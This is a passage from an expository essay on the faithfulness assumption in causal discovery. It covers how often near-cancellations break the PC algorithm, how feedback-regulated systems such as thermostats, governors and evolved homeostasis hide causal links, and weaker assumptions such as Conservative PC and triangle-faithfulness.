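and that turns each surface into a band with some thickness. Suppose each coefficient lies between −1 and 1, so that the possible triangles fill a cube. With λ = 0.1, the band for X1 and X2 contains every triangle in which a is between about −0.1 and 0.1, which is a tenth of the cube. The three flat bands together take up more than a quarter of it, and the three curved ones add to that.

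Larger graphs have many more bands. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible conditioning sets, so there are 11,520 partial correlations. Each one that d-separation does not force to zero adds a band. The polynomials also tend to have higher degrees in larger and denser graphs, and a higher-degree surface can curve more and so take up more of the space.

Uhler and colleagues turned this into a general upper bound on the excluded volume, but it contains constants that nobody knows how to calculate. For three kinds of graph, they also proved lower bounds of the form 1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ, where m depends on the graph and the number of variables, p. The last column shows these lower bounds for p = 10 and λ = 0.01.

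| Graph, ignoring arrow directions | m | Share excluded, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | p − 1 | 9% |
| Single ring | p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2 | 37% |
| Two variables linked through all the others | (p − 2)(2ᵖ⁻³ + 1) | over 99.9% |

A tree has only one route between any two variables, so routes cannot cancel and violations come only from weak effects. In the last graph, one variable affects another through eight intermediates, and routes can nearly cancel in a great many ways once a researcher conditions on some of the variables.

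They then ran simulations, generating 10,000 random graphs for each setting and drawing the coefficients uniformly from −1 to 1. Among graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, nearly 100% violated strong faithfulness at λ = 0.1, about 90% at λ = 0.01 and about 70% at λ = 0.001. Detecting a correlation of 0.001 with 80% probability takes nearly eight million observations. Violations were more common in denser graphs and in graphs with more variables.

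Ruling out weak effects reduces these failures only in some kinds of graph. Requiring every coefficient in the simulations to be at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in size helped a great deal for trees and somewhat less for rings, but made hardly any difference for the graphs with many intermediates or for dense random graphs. The failures in those graphs come from cancellation, which can happen with strong arrows as well as weak ones.

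PC doesn't use all 11,520 partial correlations, so full strong faithfulness is a stronger condition than it needs. Uhler and colleagues therefore also studied a restricted version that covers only adjacent pairs and unshielded triples and limits the size of the conditioning sets for adjacent pairs. They regard this version as essentially necessary for PC to be consistent when the number of variables can grow with the sample size. In simulations of the adjacency part, the restriction lowered the violation rate for random graphs only slightly, and mostly in sparse graphs. It helped much more for single rings.

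These results count against using PC in genetics, where variables can far outnumber samples. Even for trees with a bounded number of neighbours, the lower bound goes to zero only if the number of variables grows more slowly than √(n/log n). PC will still run on such data, but its guarantee depends on an assumption that almost no randomly drawn system satisfies.

The percentages depend on the even spread of coefficients. All the surfaces pass through the point where every coefficient is zero, so a prior concentrated near zero would give more violations, and one concentrated near −1 and 1 would give fewer. Strong faithfulness also fails if even one partial correlation among thousands is tiny, though PC might miss only one edge as a result, or none. The 70% is therefore the share of systems that lose the guarantee, and is a poor measure of how wrong the resulting graphs would be.

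### Neural causal discovery

In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) measured the errors directly for a different kind of method, neural causal discovery. It uses neural networks to model how each variable depends on its causes, then searches for the graph with the best score, without running independence tests. The score rewards a good fit to the data and penalises extra arrows.

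Because their mechanisms were nonlinear, they replaced ordinary partial correlations with Spearman correlations, which compare ranks. Sampling noise makes it hard to tell a zero correlation from a small one, so they couldn't take λ to be the smallest correlation that d-separation does not force to zero. They tried different thresholds, treated every correlation below the threshold as a d-separation, and compared these predicted d-separations with those in the true graph. Their estimate of λ is the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the share of predicted d-separations that are correct with the share of true d-separations that are predicted.

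This estimate is rough. Across ten datasets of 10,000 observations from the same system, the estimates varied by about 11% of their value when λ was above 0.1, but by about 70% when it was below 0.01. A rank correlation can also be near zero when the dependence is strong but U-shaped, and a neural network might well detect that dependence.

With that caveat, the results for nonlinear systems resemble those for linear ones. For sparse random graphs with only six variables, about half of the distributions were strong-faithful at λ = 0.03 and 20% at λ = 0.1. The share fell as graphs got larger or denser.

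Next they designed a method to have as few other sources of error as possible. They generated 90 datasets from random graphs with five variables, using small neural networks as the mechanisms. For each variable and each possible set of causes, they trained a separate network of the same design as the one that generated the data, repeated the training three times and averaged the results. Then they scored every possible graph so that they could not miss the best one. The method is far too slow for larger problems, but it gives a rough idea of the best that similar methods could do.

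| Observations | Datasets with the correct equivalence class, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| 80 | 6 |
| 250 | 26 |
| 2,500 | 34 |
| 8,000 | 35 |

With 8,000 observations, the method got 55 of the 90 wrong, and on average almost a quarter of the edges were incorrect. Datasets that it solved with 20 observations had an estimated λ of around 0.2, while those it solved only with all 8,000 had estimates below 0.05.

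More data still helped despite the plateau. In a closer look at ten systems, the average number of graphs that scored significantly better than the best graph in the true class fell from 45.5 with 800 observations to 7.1 with 2,500 and 1.3 with 8,000. But one better-scoring graph is enough to prevent recovery. The penalty may also contribute to the plateau. If the score averages the fit over observations, an arrow that improves the average by less than the penalty will stay out of the graph no matter how large the sample is.

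They also tested four published methods (DCDI, BayesDAG, DiBS and SDCD). On graphs with ten variables, the average F1 scores for edges were between 0.52 and 0.61, where 1 is perfect. DCDI stopped improving at about 250 observations and DiBS at about 800. Across 90 distributions, a higher estimated λ was associated with fewer errors (rank correlation −0.46). I expect density explains part of that link, since denser graphs tend to have a lower λ and more edges to get wrong.

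 Density alone could produce such a pattern even if faithfulness did not matter.

These figures come from the February 2025 version, in which Olko and colleagues blamed neural networks' inability to distinguish real causal relationships from absent ones in finite samples. In the version published that July, they trace the problem more specifically to errors in estimating the likelihood score, and they limit the claim about faithfulness to methods that use a penalised likelihood. They still conclude that the field needs a new approach. The experiments support this conclusion for random neural mechanisms on random graphs, but real systems may have a higher λ, as they acknowledged in February.

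### More data, other scores and known order

PC is pointwise consistent, so collecting more data eventually works for any faithful distribution, but a researcher can't know when to stop. One who finds no correlation between X1 and X3 in 10,000 observations can't tell whether c is −0.4, c is −0.399, or the arrow is missing, and these possibilities call for different decisions about X2.

Score-based methods avoid independence tests, but the impossibility theorem also applies to them. They can still succeed under a different assumption. Uhler and colleagues point to a penalised maximum-likelihood method that, instead of strong faithfulness, requires sufficiently large coefficients under different orderings of the variables. When they wrote, it was not known how often this condition holds or how it relates to strong faithfulness.

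Yi, He and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging evidence in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*. They ran over 70,000 experiments to test twelve algorithms under eight violated assumptions, including faithfulness. Differentiable methods, which search for a graph by gradient descent, held up well in the commonly used scenarios except when the researchers rescaled every variable to have the same variance.

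That exception matters because the linear simulations gave every noise term the same variance, and equal noise variances are enough to identify a linear graph without faithfulness. In the cancelling triangle, the three noise variances are equal, but in the collider that generates the same data they are not, so anyone who knew that the variances were equal could reject the collider. But real variables are measured in different units, such as kilograms, dollars or test scores, and there is usually no reason to expect their noise variances to be equal.

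Knowing the order of the variables helps much more. If researchers know that X1 comes before X2 and X2 before X3, and have measured all the common causes, they only need to find out whether a, b and c are zero. They can test c by checking whether X1 and X3 are correlated given X2. In the cancelling triangle that correlation is −0.34, and about 70 observations are enough for an 80% chance of detecting it. The cancellation no longer matters because the researchers don't have to interpret the lack of an overall correlation between X1 and X3.

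Hidden common causes bring the problem back, even when the time order is known. In an example from Robins and colleagues, smoking raises a measure of disease by 0.72, and an unmeasured factor raises smoking by 0.9 and lowers disease by 0.8. Since 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, smoking and disease are uncorrelated. If the factor lowers disease by 0.79 instead, the distribution is faithful, but the correlation is only 0.009, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 97,000 people. Even if it were detected, the right answer would be "no conclusion", because a hidden factor could also explain it.

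Measuring every common cause is not always enough either. If a common cause is continuous or has very many possible values, few people in the sample will share a value, so researchers can make few like-with-like comparisons. Robins and colleagues note that no uniformly consistent test exists in that case unless the researcher also assumes something about how smoothly smoking or disease varies with the common cause.

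A randomised experiment does allow uniformly consistent tests. If researchers assign the exposure at random, the hidden factor cannot influence it, so the difference in outcomes between the groups estimates the causal effect. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that interventions should take precedence over conditional independence testing.

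## The case that regulated systems break it

Uhler and colleagues drew the coefficients in their simulations at random, so every near-cancellation was an accident. In many real systems, however, engineers, governments or natural selection tend to keep the parameter settings that hold something steady, and effects often cancel at those settings. The measure-zero argument gives such settings a probability of zero only if the parameters come from a smooth distribution, and parameters selected in this way don't.

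### Cancellation on purpose

The economist Kevin Hoover and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright both object to assuming faithfulness where some process selects for effects that cancel out, though neither thinks it is always a bad assumption. *Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition* (Steel 2006) quotes them both before replying. Hoover's example is macroeconomic policy, where policymakers try to set parameters so that an unwanted effect disappears. The better they do this, the more common cancellations become. Cartwright makes a similar point about machines, medicine and social institutions, where people offset the bad effects of things they want to keep, sometimes by plan and sometimes by "less systematic fiddling".

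Steel illustrates the objection with a city that widens and resurfaces its roads. Suppose the improvement directly prevents ten deaths a year but also encourages extra speeding, which causes fifteen. The city hires police to discourage speeding, but because money is tight, it stops hiring once the extra speeding causes only ten deaths a year. The improvement now has no net effect on deaths, and a researcher who assumes faithfulness will conclude that it has no effect at all. In terms of the earlier triangle, the city has adjusted a until ab = −c.

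A policy can affect an outcome without being correlated with it, even when it controls that outcome poorly. Suppose a central bank knows how much its interest rate shifts inflation, and sets the rate to offset its best forecast of the next shock. The remaining inflation is the bank's forecast error. That error must be uncorrelated with the forecast, since otherwise the bank could have used the correlation to forecast better. Because the bank sets the rate from the forecast, the error is also uncorrelated with the rate. Inflation can therefore vary widely and still show no correlation with the interest rate that helps to control it.

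### Balance through evolution

Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, extends the objection to living things. Andersen points out that rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people come across them constantly because they don't pick numbers at random from the number line. Organisms don't get their parameters at random either. Even if every combination of values had once been equally likely, animals that couldn't keep their internal conditions steady would have died, and the survivors' values would cluster around balanced ones.

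Andersen's main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the salinity of the water changes with the tides and the seasons. Slugs on reefs cope with small changes by exchanging water and ions with their surroundings, but this fails when the changes are extreme. Estuary slugs can also seal off the mantle, and two ion pumps in their muscle cells work together to keep the ions in balance. Andersen argues that external salinity affects internal salinity in several ways, but that the two are independent over the whole range in which the slugs normally live. If so, the example also violates Pearl's stronger condition of stability, because the balance holds when the surroundings change.

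The evidence for exact independence is weak, though. Andersen quotes the biologists Berger and Kharazova, who report that sodium and potassium concentrations in the muscle cells both fall at low salinity and rise at high salinity. The slugs evidently keep something other than these two concentrations in balance.

Andersen anticipates doubts of this kind and replies that a near-balance does just as much harm. Timing can also make data look unfaithful when the system isn't. An instrument that takes a reading every 500 milliseconds will miss a recovery that takes 50. If a system oscillates around its target and the readings are taken at the same frequency, they will miss the oscillation too. The right experiment would reveal the hidden link, but researchers would need to know the graph they are looking for in order to choose it. Andersen concludes that researchers studying such a system should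 start by expecting at least one misleading independence.

### A controller in two equations

The examples so far involve effects that offset each other. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows that a regulated system can hide its causal links without any matching of parameters. The system has two equations:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

P is the controlled variable, such as the temperature of a room, and R is its target. O is the controller's output, such as heating, and D is the disturbance, which is everything else that affects P. The output rises while P is below the target and falls while P is above it. This is an integrating controller, because its output adds up past errors. The gain, k, sets how fast the output responds. The controller never measures D.

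Kennaway set the gain to 100, held the target at 0 and let D vary smoothly and randomly on a timescale of about one second. The controller settles in about a hundredth of a second, so it had plenty of time to respond. A simulated run of 1,000 seconds gave these correlations:

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
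| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No | −0.999 |

The only strong correlation is between the disturbance and the output, which have no direct link. The disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable, which is almost uncorrelated with both.

All three numbers follow from the equations. With the target at 0, P is −1/k times the rate of change of O. The average of O times its rate of change over a period is half the change in O², divided by the length of the period. As long as O stays within bounds, this average shrinks to zero as the period gets longer, so O and P are uncorrelated in the long run.

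Since D = P − O, the variance of D is then the sum of the variances of P and O. The correlation between D and P is the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. In Kennaway's run, the standard deviation of D was 23.2 times that of P, so this correlation is 1/23.2, or 0.043. The correlation between O and D is −√(1 − 0.043²), or −0.999.

The first step doesn't depend on the size of the gain or the shape of the disturbance. Every positive gain gives zero correlation, whereas in the triangle, changing one coefficient from −0.4 to −0.3 was enough to bring the correlation back. Kennaway also found that a short delay between the output and its effect made little difference, as long as the controller remained stable.

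The correlation between the disturbance and the controlled variable is less robust because it reflects how imperfect the control is. Doubling the gain would roughly halve it. Kennaway also tried a gain of 1 with disturbances ten times as fast, which the controller was too slow to counter. The pattern of correlations changed completely, but the output and the controlled variable remained uncorrelated.

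Suppose a researcher takes readings of O, P and D at widely spaced times and runs PC on them. If the tests miss the correlation of 0.043, PC joins the heating to the weather and leaves the room temperature unconnected. If the tests detect it, PC makes the worse error of returning O → D ← P, a graph in which the heating and the room temperature cause the weather, because O and P are independent and both are correlated with D. PC assumes that there are no causal loops, and this system has one, but the data show no sign of it. Kennaway observes that the data from each of these systems are faithful to some graph, but never to the right one.

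Measuring the disturbance D would help, because P equals O + D exactly. But D stands for every outside influence, and few researchers could measure them all. When Kennaway left a tenth of D's variance unmeasured, the correlation between P and the measurable part of O + D fell from 1 to 0.13, because the unmeasured part varied about seven times as much as P did.

### No correlation, or no dependence?

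Faithfulness is about independence, and two variables can be uncorrelated without being independent. In Kennaway's simplest example, the current through a capacitor is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage across it, so the two are uncorrelated over a long run. There is only one causal link, so the lack of correlation doesn't come from causal effects cancelling out. If the voltage follows a sine wave, a plot of current against voltage traces an ellipse, and a measure that detects any kind of dependence, such as mutual information, would find the connection.

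Even mutual information can fail to detect the link between voltage and current when the voltage varies smoothly and randomly. If the voltage is normally distributed, voltage and current at any one moment are independent, because jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are always independent. Two voltage readings in quick succession would nearly determine the current. But when the readings are further apart than the time over which the voltage changes, they contain practically no information about the link, however many there are. The same applies to the output and the controlled variable in the two-equation system.

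The correlation of 0.043, however, reflects a real dependence between the disturbance and the controlled variable. The equations imply it, and Kennaway's figures changed only in the third decimal place from run to run. Kennaway treats the correlation as indistinguishable from zero because two unrelated signals of this kind often show one that large in a run of the same length. The difficulty, as in the previous section, is that weak dependence is hard to detect.

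*When Dependence Disappears*, a paper on nonlinear systems, gives an example that falls between the two. It describes an ecosystem in which predators reduce the growth of their prey in one phase and increase it in another. If the system spends equal time in each phase, pooled data may show almost no relationship. This mainly removes the correlation. Predators would still push prey growth strongly up or down when they are numerous and hardly at all when they are scarce, so a test that looked at the spread in prey growth would find the link. The paper presents this as unfaithfulness without fine-tuning, but equal time in each phase is also a kind of balance. If the split were 60 to 40 and the effects were equal in size, a fifth of the effect would remain after averaging.

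### Unrolling the loop in time

The controller's graph has a loop because O affects P and P affects O. The definitions of d-separation and faithfulness used so far apply only to graphs without loops. Indexing the variables by time removes the loop, as it did for income and consumption. The output at one step then depends on the output and the controlled variable at the previous step.

This helps a lot if the steps are short. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a gain of 100 changes the output by −0.1 times P at each step. Anyone who knows the current output and P can calculate the next output, so P and the next output are strongly dependent given the current output. A researcher with readings that frequent could find the arrow from P to O.

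The correlation between O and P at the same moment is also no longer exactly zero. When the first equation is computed in discrete steps, the correlation is half the product of the gain, the step length and the ratio of P's standard deviation to O's. With Kennaway's numbers this is 0.002, as in the table. The unrolled system therefore no longer violates faithfulness through this correlation, but a researcher would need nearly two million independent observations for an 80% chance of detecting the dependence.

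Unrolling helps less over longer gaps. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, uses the example of the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a spindle with two balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and close a valve, which reduces the steam supply and slows the engine. In the unrolled graph, a brief change in the load at step 0 affects the speed, which affects the valve, and so on up to step 100. By then the engine has recovered, so the early load and the late speed are uncorrelated even though an unbroken path connects them. The influence fades along a chain rather than being cancelled by a second route, so Weinberger holds that the measure-zero argument, which is about cancelling parameters, does not apply.

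A regulated variable may still depend slightly on the disturbance. In Kennaway's controller, if D jumps and stays at its new value, P is off target by 37% of the jump after a hundredth of a second and by about 0.005% after a tenth of a second. The unrolled model can therefore be faithful even when the dependence is far too small to measure.

Unrolling also requires data on the right variables. *When Dependence Disappears* points out that if researchers can't observe which phase an ecosystem is in, adding time indices to the predator and prey variables won't stop the opposite effects from averaging out. It suggests methods that look for causal links in the geometry of a system's trajectories instead of its independences. These methods can fail, though, when variables are synchronized or share a seasonal driver.

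### Steel's reply

Steel accepts that policymakers and evolution can push parameters towards cancellation, but argues that exact cancellation is still very improbable. In biology and social science, the parameters depend on many factors that vary continuously and are not perfectly coordinated. Steel compares exact cancellation to two children swapping places in a bath without ever changing the water level, which even identical twins would probably fail to do if they tried.

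Steel identifies two conditions that together make near-cancellations probable. One is selection, a process that pushes the parameters towards values that cancel, and the other is homogeneity, meaning that little else disturbs the parameters. Hoover and Cartwright show at most that selection is common. Steel argues that homogeneity usually fails in the complex systems where people use causal discovery. For example, drivers' habits, weather and enforcement all change, and the effect of better roads on speeding changes with them. Steel concedes that both conditions may hold in gene-knockout experiments, where the animals are nearly identical.

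This reply is fairly convincing for a city that hires its police once and makes no later adjustments. But it doesn't establish how much disturbance is enough. In the triangle, an imbalance of 0.01 took about 129,000 observations to detect, so planners could miss their target by that much and still mislead almost any study. The reply is even less convincing when there is feedback. A city that watched the death rate and kept adjusting its police force could correct for new influences as they arose. Kennaway's controller depends even less on homogeneity, because it works at any positive gain and responds to the disturbances themselves.

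### Weinberger's defence by context

Weinberger has defended faithfulness without claiming that cancellations are rare, starting from the question of why the parameters match. If something coordinated them, it is a variable that the usual rules of causal modelling require the researcher to include.

In the road example, the city decides how many police to hire based on how dangerous the roads and the speeding are. The factors behind that danger affect deaths directly and affect speeding through the hiring decision, so they are a common cause that the triangle leaves out. PC already assumes that no common cause is missing. In the evolution example, the problem is the sample, because animals whose parameters didn't match have died. A researcher who studies only living animals has conditioned on survival, a common effect of the parameters, and this makes the parameters dependent, as in the burglar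 alarm example.

Once the model includes the missing variables, faithfulness fails only if the effects cancel for every value those variables can take. That seems unlikely in both examples, because the city could have hired nobody and some animals were born with parameters that didn't match. Across all cities, or all animals including the dead ones, the statistical dependence between cause and effect reappears.

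Some cancellations might still happen by coincidence. For these, Weinberger falls back on a version of the Occam's razor defence, adding that a model that relies on a coincidence doesn't explain why its parameters match. That is a reason to prefer the faithful graph when a researcher doesn't know how likely a coincidence is, but it is a weak reason if the researcher knows that cancellations are common in the system.

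So whether to assume faithfulness depends on the context, especially on whether the researcher's variables and sample are adequate. This helps a researcher who can compare cities with different policies, but one with data from a single city, or only from living animals, will still get the wrong graph. Weinberger's argument attributes that error to a missing variable or a biased sample rather than a failure of faithfulness, but doesn't correct it.

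Weinberger now thinks that the traditional defences of faithfulness don't extend to homeostasis, the regulation by which a system holds some quantity steady, and expects widespread failures there. Weinberger's new defence is that these failures do no harm if the model matches the timescale of the data. For a room with a thermostat, a short-run model should show that turning on an oven warms the room, but a long-run model should not. The thermostat will bring the temperature back, so in the long run the oven isn't a cause of the room's temperature. Weinberger even argues that such failures make causal knowledge possible, because if every small disturbance had lasting effects, nobody could say anything simple about what causes what.

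However, some regulators don't erase lasting effects. Weinberger (2025) points out in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that the Watt governor does not keep an engine at constant speed, as is commonly believed. It is a proportional controller, meaning its output depends on the current deviation, so the engine runs somewhat slower under a permanently heavier load. An integrating controller, such as a car's cruise control, can restore the original speed. The governor therefore masks brief changes in load, but a permanent change still affects the engine's speed.

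Whether the long-run model is harmless also depends on how people use it. In Kennaway's system, if the disturbance changes slowly enough, the controlled variable stays at its target and the output mirrors the disturbance. A long-run graph with an arrow from the weather to the heating, and none from the heating to the temperature, describes this correctly. But if someone concluded from the graph that the heating doesn't affect the temperature and switched it off, the room would soon get cold. Weinberger acknowledges that long-run models fail when an intervention disables the feedback, and that a researcher who only ran PC on long-run data couldn't tell which interventions do this.

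### Knowing that a system is regulated

Whether these replies work depends largely on whether the researcher can know in advance that something is regulating the system. A researcher who knows that a room has a thermostat can take faster readings, record the furnace and the weather, and avoid concluding anything from a steady temperature. Without that knowledge, the researcher will see only that the temperature seems unrelated to the furnace.

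Kennaway describes a way to find out, the psychologist William Powers's Test for the Controlled Variable. The researcher disturbs something that ought to affect a variable. If the variable hardly moves, the researcher looks for something else that changed in a way that opposed the disturbance. For example, a candle near a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the furnace cuts back. This suggests a control system only to someone who already expects a candle to warm a room. Andersen makes the same point about the slugs. Biologists know that salinity matters to slugs, so when they find that internal and external salinity are independent, they look for a mechanism that explains it. Without that knowledge, the independence would look like evidence that the two are unconnected.

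Researchers can easily learn that a variable is regulated when people built the regulator, as with thermostats and cruise control, or announced the policy, as with central banks. They can then avoid treating an independence that involves that variable as evidence of a missing arrow. But in a cell or an ecosystem, the regulator may be what researchers are trying to discover. Better regulation is also harder to detect in observational data. In Kennaway's controller, a gain of 200 would leave a correlation of only about 0.02 between the disturbance and the variable it disturbs.

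## The case for weaker assumptions

A researcher who doesn't know that a system is regulated can sometimes still tell from the data that faithfulness has failed. Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, call a failure undetectable if the distribution is faithful to some wrong graph, as the cancelling triangle's distribution is to the collider. If the distribution is faithful to no graph, the failure is detectable, because no graph has exactly the independences that the tests find.

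This suggests assuming only the part of faithfulness that data can't check, and testing the rest. Zhang and Spirtes point out that the usual defences of faithfulness only cover the uncheckable part. Occam's razor favours a faithful graph over an unfaithful one that fits equally well, but it gives no reason to expect that a faithful graph exists. And the argument that exact cancellations are improbable doesn't apply to failures that involve no cancellation.

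### Testing the arrowheads

The two parts of faithfulness that PC relies on have exact definitions:

- Adjacency-faithfulness: if an arrow joins X and Y, they are dependent given every set of other variables, including the empty set.
- Orientation-faithfulness: in an unshielded triple X – Y – Z, if Y is a collider, X and Z are dependent given every set that contains Y. If Y is not a collider, they are dependent given every set that does not contain Y.

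The second can fail without any balancing of effects. In a story that Zhang and Spirtes take from the philosopher Michael McDermott, a right-handed terrorist is about to press a detonator when a dog bites his right hand, so he presses it with his left. The bomb explodes if he presses the detonator with either hand and not otherwise, so the bite affects which hand he uses but not whether the bomb explodes. The bite and the explosion are therefore independent, both unconditionally and given the hand. With data on many such cases, PC would make the hand a collider, which would mean that explosions affect which hand people use.

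Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang showed in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* that tests can reveal a failure of orientation-faithfulness if adjacency-faithfulness holds. The Markov condition implies that X and Z are independent given some set that excludes Y if Y is a collider, or some set that includes Y if it isn't. Orientation-faithfulness fails for the triple exactly when X and Z are independent given sets of both kinds, which a researcher can check without knowing the true graph.

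Their Conservative PC algorithm finds edges in the same way as PC. For each unshielded triple X – Y – Z, it then tests X and Z given every subset of X's neighbours and every subset of Z's neighbours, and looks at the sets that make them independent:

- If none of these sets contains Y, it makes Y a collider.
- If all of them contain Y, it records that Y is not a collider.
- If only some of them contain Y, it marks the triple as unfaithful and draws no conclusion from it.

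With perfect tests, the Markov condition and adjacency-faithfulness are enough to make every arrowhead correct. If full faithfulness holds as well, the output is the same as PC's.

Zhang and Spirtes illustrate this with a version of the thrombosis example in which the pill raises the risk only through a chemical in the blood and lowers it by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects cancel, PC finds the pill and thrombosis independent and wrongly makes pregnancy a collider. Conservative PC also finds the two variables independent given both the chemical and pregnancy, so it marks the triples that link the pill to thrombosis as unfaithful. It can still correctly infer that the chemical and pregnancy both cause thrombosis.

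Ramsey and colleagues compared PC with Conservative PC on simulated linear systems of 5 to 100 variables, with 1,000 observations each. Conservative PC was only slightly slower. It drew far fewer false arrowheads than PC and missed about as many true ones. It marked about 30% of unshielded triples as unfaithful in the sparser graphs and 40% in the denser ones. The coefficients were drawn from continuous ranges, so exact violations of faithfulness had probability zero, and these marks reflect near-violations and errors in the tests.

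The extra test guards against false colliders when an arrow is weak. Suppose the true graph is a chain A → B → C with one very weak arrow, and the researcher knows the edges but not their directions. However large the sample, some chains are weak enough that PC will probably miss the dependence between A and C and draw a collider. Conservative PC draws one only if it also finds A and C dependent given B. In a chain they are independent given B, so the mistake requires detecting a dependence that doesn't exist, and a researcher can control how often that happens. This makes the choice between collider and non-collider uniformly consistent once the edges are right. The impossibility theorem of Robins and his co-authors still holds, because it applies when the edges are unknown too.

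### Doubting the missing edges

Conservative PC doesn't help with the original cancelling triangle. The algorithm deletes a real edge before it runs the extra test, and that test only supports the wrong collider.

Some wrongly deleted edges leave evidence, as in the earlier four-variable example, where a direct effect of X on Y cancels the effect along X → Z → W → Y. Zhang and Spirtes traced the undetectable failures to triangles, which are sets of three variables all joined to one another. Triangle-faithfulness applies the two requirements of orientation-faithfulness to triangles instead of unshielded triples. For X, Y and Z in a triangle, X and Z must be dependent given every set that excludes Y if Y is not a collider between them, and given every set that includes Y if Y is a collider.

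They proved that if the Markov condition, triangle-faithfulness and the minimality axiom hold, every remaining failure of faithfulness is detectable. Undetectable failures can therefore occur only in graphs with a triangle, which is one more reason to trust causal discovery in sparse graphs. The failure in the dog-bite story is detectable, and so is the one in a thermostat if the researcher records the furnace and the temperature at each time step. The failure in Kennaway's controller is undetectable when the controller is sampled at long intervals.

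Spirtes and Zhang turned the theorem into an algorithm called Very Conservative SGS. It treats each deleted edge as only apparently absent, then tries to confirm the absence. If a triple is ambiguous by Conservative PC's test, no edge joins its outer variables, because such an edge would violate triangle-faithfulness. The algorithm also lists every equivalence class that its results allow, and confirms all the missing edges if every class satisfies the Markov condition.

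In the four-variable example, the chain that PC returns fails this check, so Very Conservative SGS leaves the missing edges unconfirmed, whereas PC reports them as absent.

Because of this caution, the algorithm, like SGS, needs far more tests and more data than PC. With *a* ambiguous triples, it may also have to check as many as 2ᵃ classes, which is over a million for 20 triples.

For finite samples, Spirtes and Zhang use k-triangle-faithfulness, which applies to linear models with normal noise. It requires each partial correlation covered by triangle-faithfulness to be at least k times as large as the coefficient of the arrow between the two variables. In the triangle with a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, the correlation between X1 and X3 is 0.078 when c is −0.3, about a quarter the size of c. When c is −0.39, the correlation is 0.008, or 2% the size of c. Setting k to 0.1 allows the first triangle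 and forbids the second. It also allows a c of 0.001, which λ-strong faithfulness with λ = 0.1 does not.

The assumption allows weak edges, so an algorithm that relies on it may miss some of them. Spirtes and Zhang therefore accept missing edges as long as their effects are small, and aim for uniformly consistent estimates of the coefficients, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. They assume a fixed limit on the number of variables, and say it is unclear whether the new assumption is much more likely to hold than the strong one.

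### Counting edges

Other assumptions compare the true graph with alternatives. SGS-minimality, named after Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, requires that no graph made by erasing some of the true graph's arrows satisfies the Markov condition. Frugality requires that no graph over the same variables with fewer edges satisfies it. *Causal Razors* (2023) describes the first as minimality by containment and the second as minimality by number. The cancelling triangle violates frugality because the collider fits the same data with two edges instead of three.

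The table shows how the assumptions are related, given the Markov condition.

| Assumption | Requirement for the true graph | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacency-faithfulness | Joined variables are never independent | Faithfulness |
| Orientation-faithfulness | The tests agree on which unshielded triples are colliders | Faithfulness |
| Triangle-faithfulness | Effects within a triangle never hide an arrow | Adjacency-faithfulness, or k-triangle-faithfulness with k above 0 |
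| Frugality | No graph that satisfies the Markov condition has fewer edges | Adjacency-faithfulness |
| Pearl's minimality | No such graph explains the same independences and more | Frugality |
| SGS-minimality | Erasing any arrow would violate the Markov condition | Pearl's minimality |

Adjacency-faithfulness implies frugality. Any graph that satisfies the Markov condition must join every pair of variables that stays dependent whichever other variables are conditioned on. An adjacency-faithful graph joins only those pairs, so no other graph that satisfies the Markov condition can have fewer edges.

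A weaker assumption normally rules out fewer graphs. Zhalama, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ASP-based Discovery of Semi-Markovian Causal Models under Weaker Assumptions*, call a weakening "conservative" if it rules out the same graphs as faithfulness whenever some graph is faithful to the distribution. Adjacency-faithfulness and frugality are both conservative if there are no hidden common causes, but adjacency-faithfulness is not if there may be some. For example, the chain V1 → V2 → V3 has a rival in which a hidden common cause of V2 and V3 replaces the second arrow. The rival has no edge between V1 and V3, so adjacency-faithfulness doesn't require them to be dependent given V2 and can't rule the rival out. Zhalama and colleagues make the assumption conservative again by extending it to all pairs that no set of measured variables can separate.

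Conservative weakenings of faithfulness lose no information when faithfulness holds, but they don't protect against undetectable failures, because they select the same wrong graph that faithfulness does. In the cancelling triangle, for example, adjacency-faithfulness and frugality both lead to the collider.

### Two coins and an exclusive-or

Weaker assumptions can help when variables have an effect only in combination. Suppose X and Y are two fair coin tosses, coded as 0 or 1, and Z is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Noise then flips Z one time in ten.

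| X | Y | Chance that Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

Someone who knows only X will give Z = 1 a 50% chance, whatever X is, because Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true of someone who knows only Y. Someone who knows both can predict Z correctly 90% of the time.

All three pairs are independent, so PC deletes all three edges in its first round and never tests whether X and Z are independent given Y, which would have shown a strong dependence. Conservative PC deletes the same edges. Very Conservative SGS also deletes them, but the empty graph implies that Z is independent of X and Y together, which is false. The algorithm would therefore leave all three pairs undecided, which is safe but not very helpful.

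The exact independence depends on the coins being fair, so it is still a measure-zero case. But with a slight bias, the dependence is still hard to detect. If Y equals 1 in 51% of tosses, the correlation between X and Z has a magnitude of about 0.016, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 31,000 observations.

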